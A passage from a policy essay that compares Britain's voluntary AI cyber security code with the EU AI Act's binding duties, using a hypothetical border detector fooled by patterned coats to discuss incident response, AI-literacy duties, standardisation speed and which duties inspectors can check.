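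The regimes also differ in what happens after an attack. Suppose patterned coats start to defeat the detector. A British border agency that followed the code would check its logs for the change, use its incident plan and ask the developer for an update. The British Army would have to stop using the detector if its behaviour fell outside acceptable limits. In the EU, the maker would have to correct a system that no longer complied, but it would not have to tell the regulator that the detector had missed dozens of smugglers unless the failure led to serious harm, such as a death.

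### Binding duties or voluntary codes

Binding duties are most useful when the people at risk have no say in the purchase. If guards fail to find a traveller in the snow, for example, that traveller did not choose the detector and cannot ask its maker for test results. The border agency can ask for them, but it may buy the cheapest model if its budget is tight. A duty on every maker also protects careful companies from competitors who save money by skipping tests. The British code provides these protections only if buyers insist on it.

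Supporters of voluntary codes can point to their speed. ETSI turned the British code into a technical specification in less than three months and a European Standard in under a year. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the border detector's maker will not have to comply before December 2027. A code is also easier to revise when attackers develop new methods. *Government publishes Code of Practice for Cyber Security of AI* (2025), by the British law firm Stevens & Bolton, links the code to the government's wider policy of encouraging innovation without restrictive legislation.

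The AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In 2026 the EU weakened this duty because it considered it too burdensome for small firms. Organisations must now take measures to support staff learning, but they need not guarantee any level of understanding. The British code is stricter on this point, since its security training must cover threats to AI and fit each person's job.

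Comparing Britain's speed with the EU's is a little unfair, because a voluntary code can be published before anyone agrees on how to measure compliance. Britain has not solved the measurement problem that delayed the EU. The best candidates for binding rules now are duties that an inspector can check without a robustness score: keeping provenance records, having outsiders attack the system before deployment, publishing the list of attacks they tried, and keeping a clean version to restore. Codes could then specify which disguises to test, and the list could change every year.
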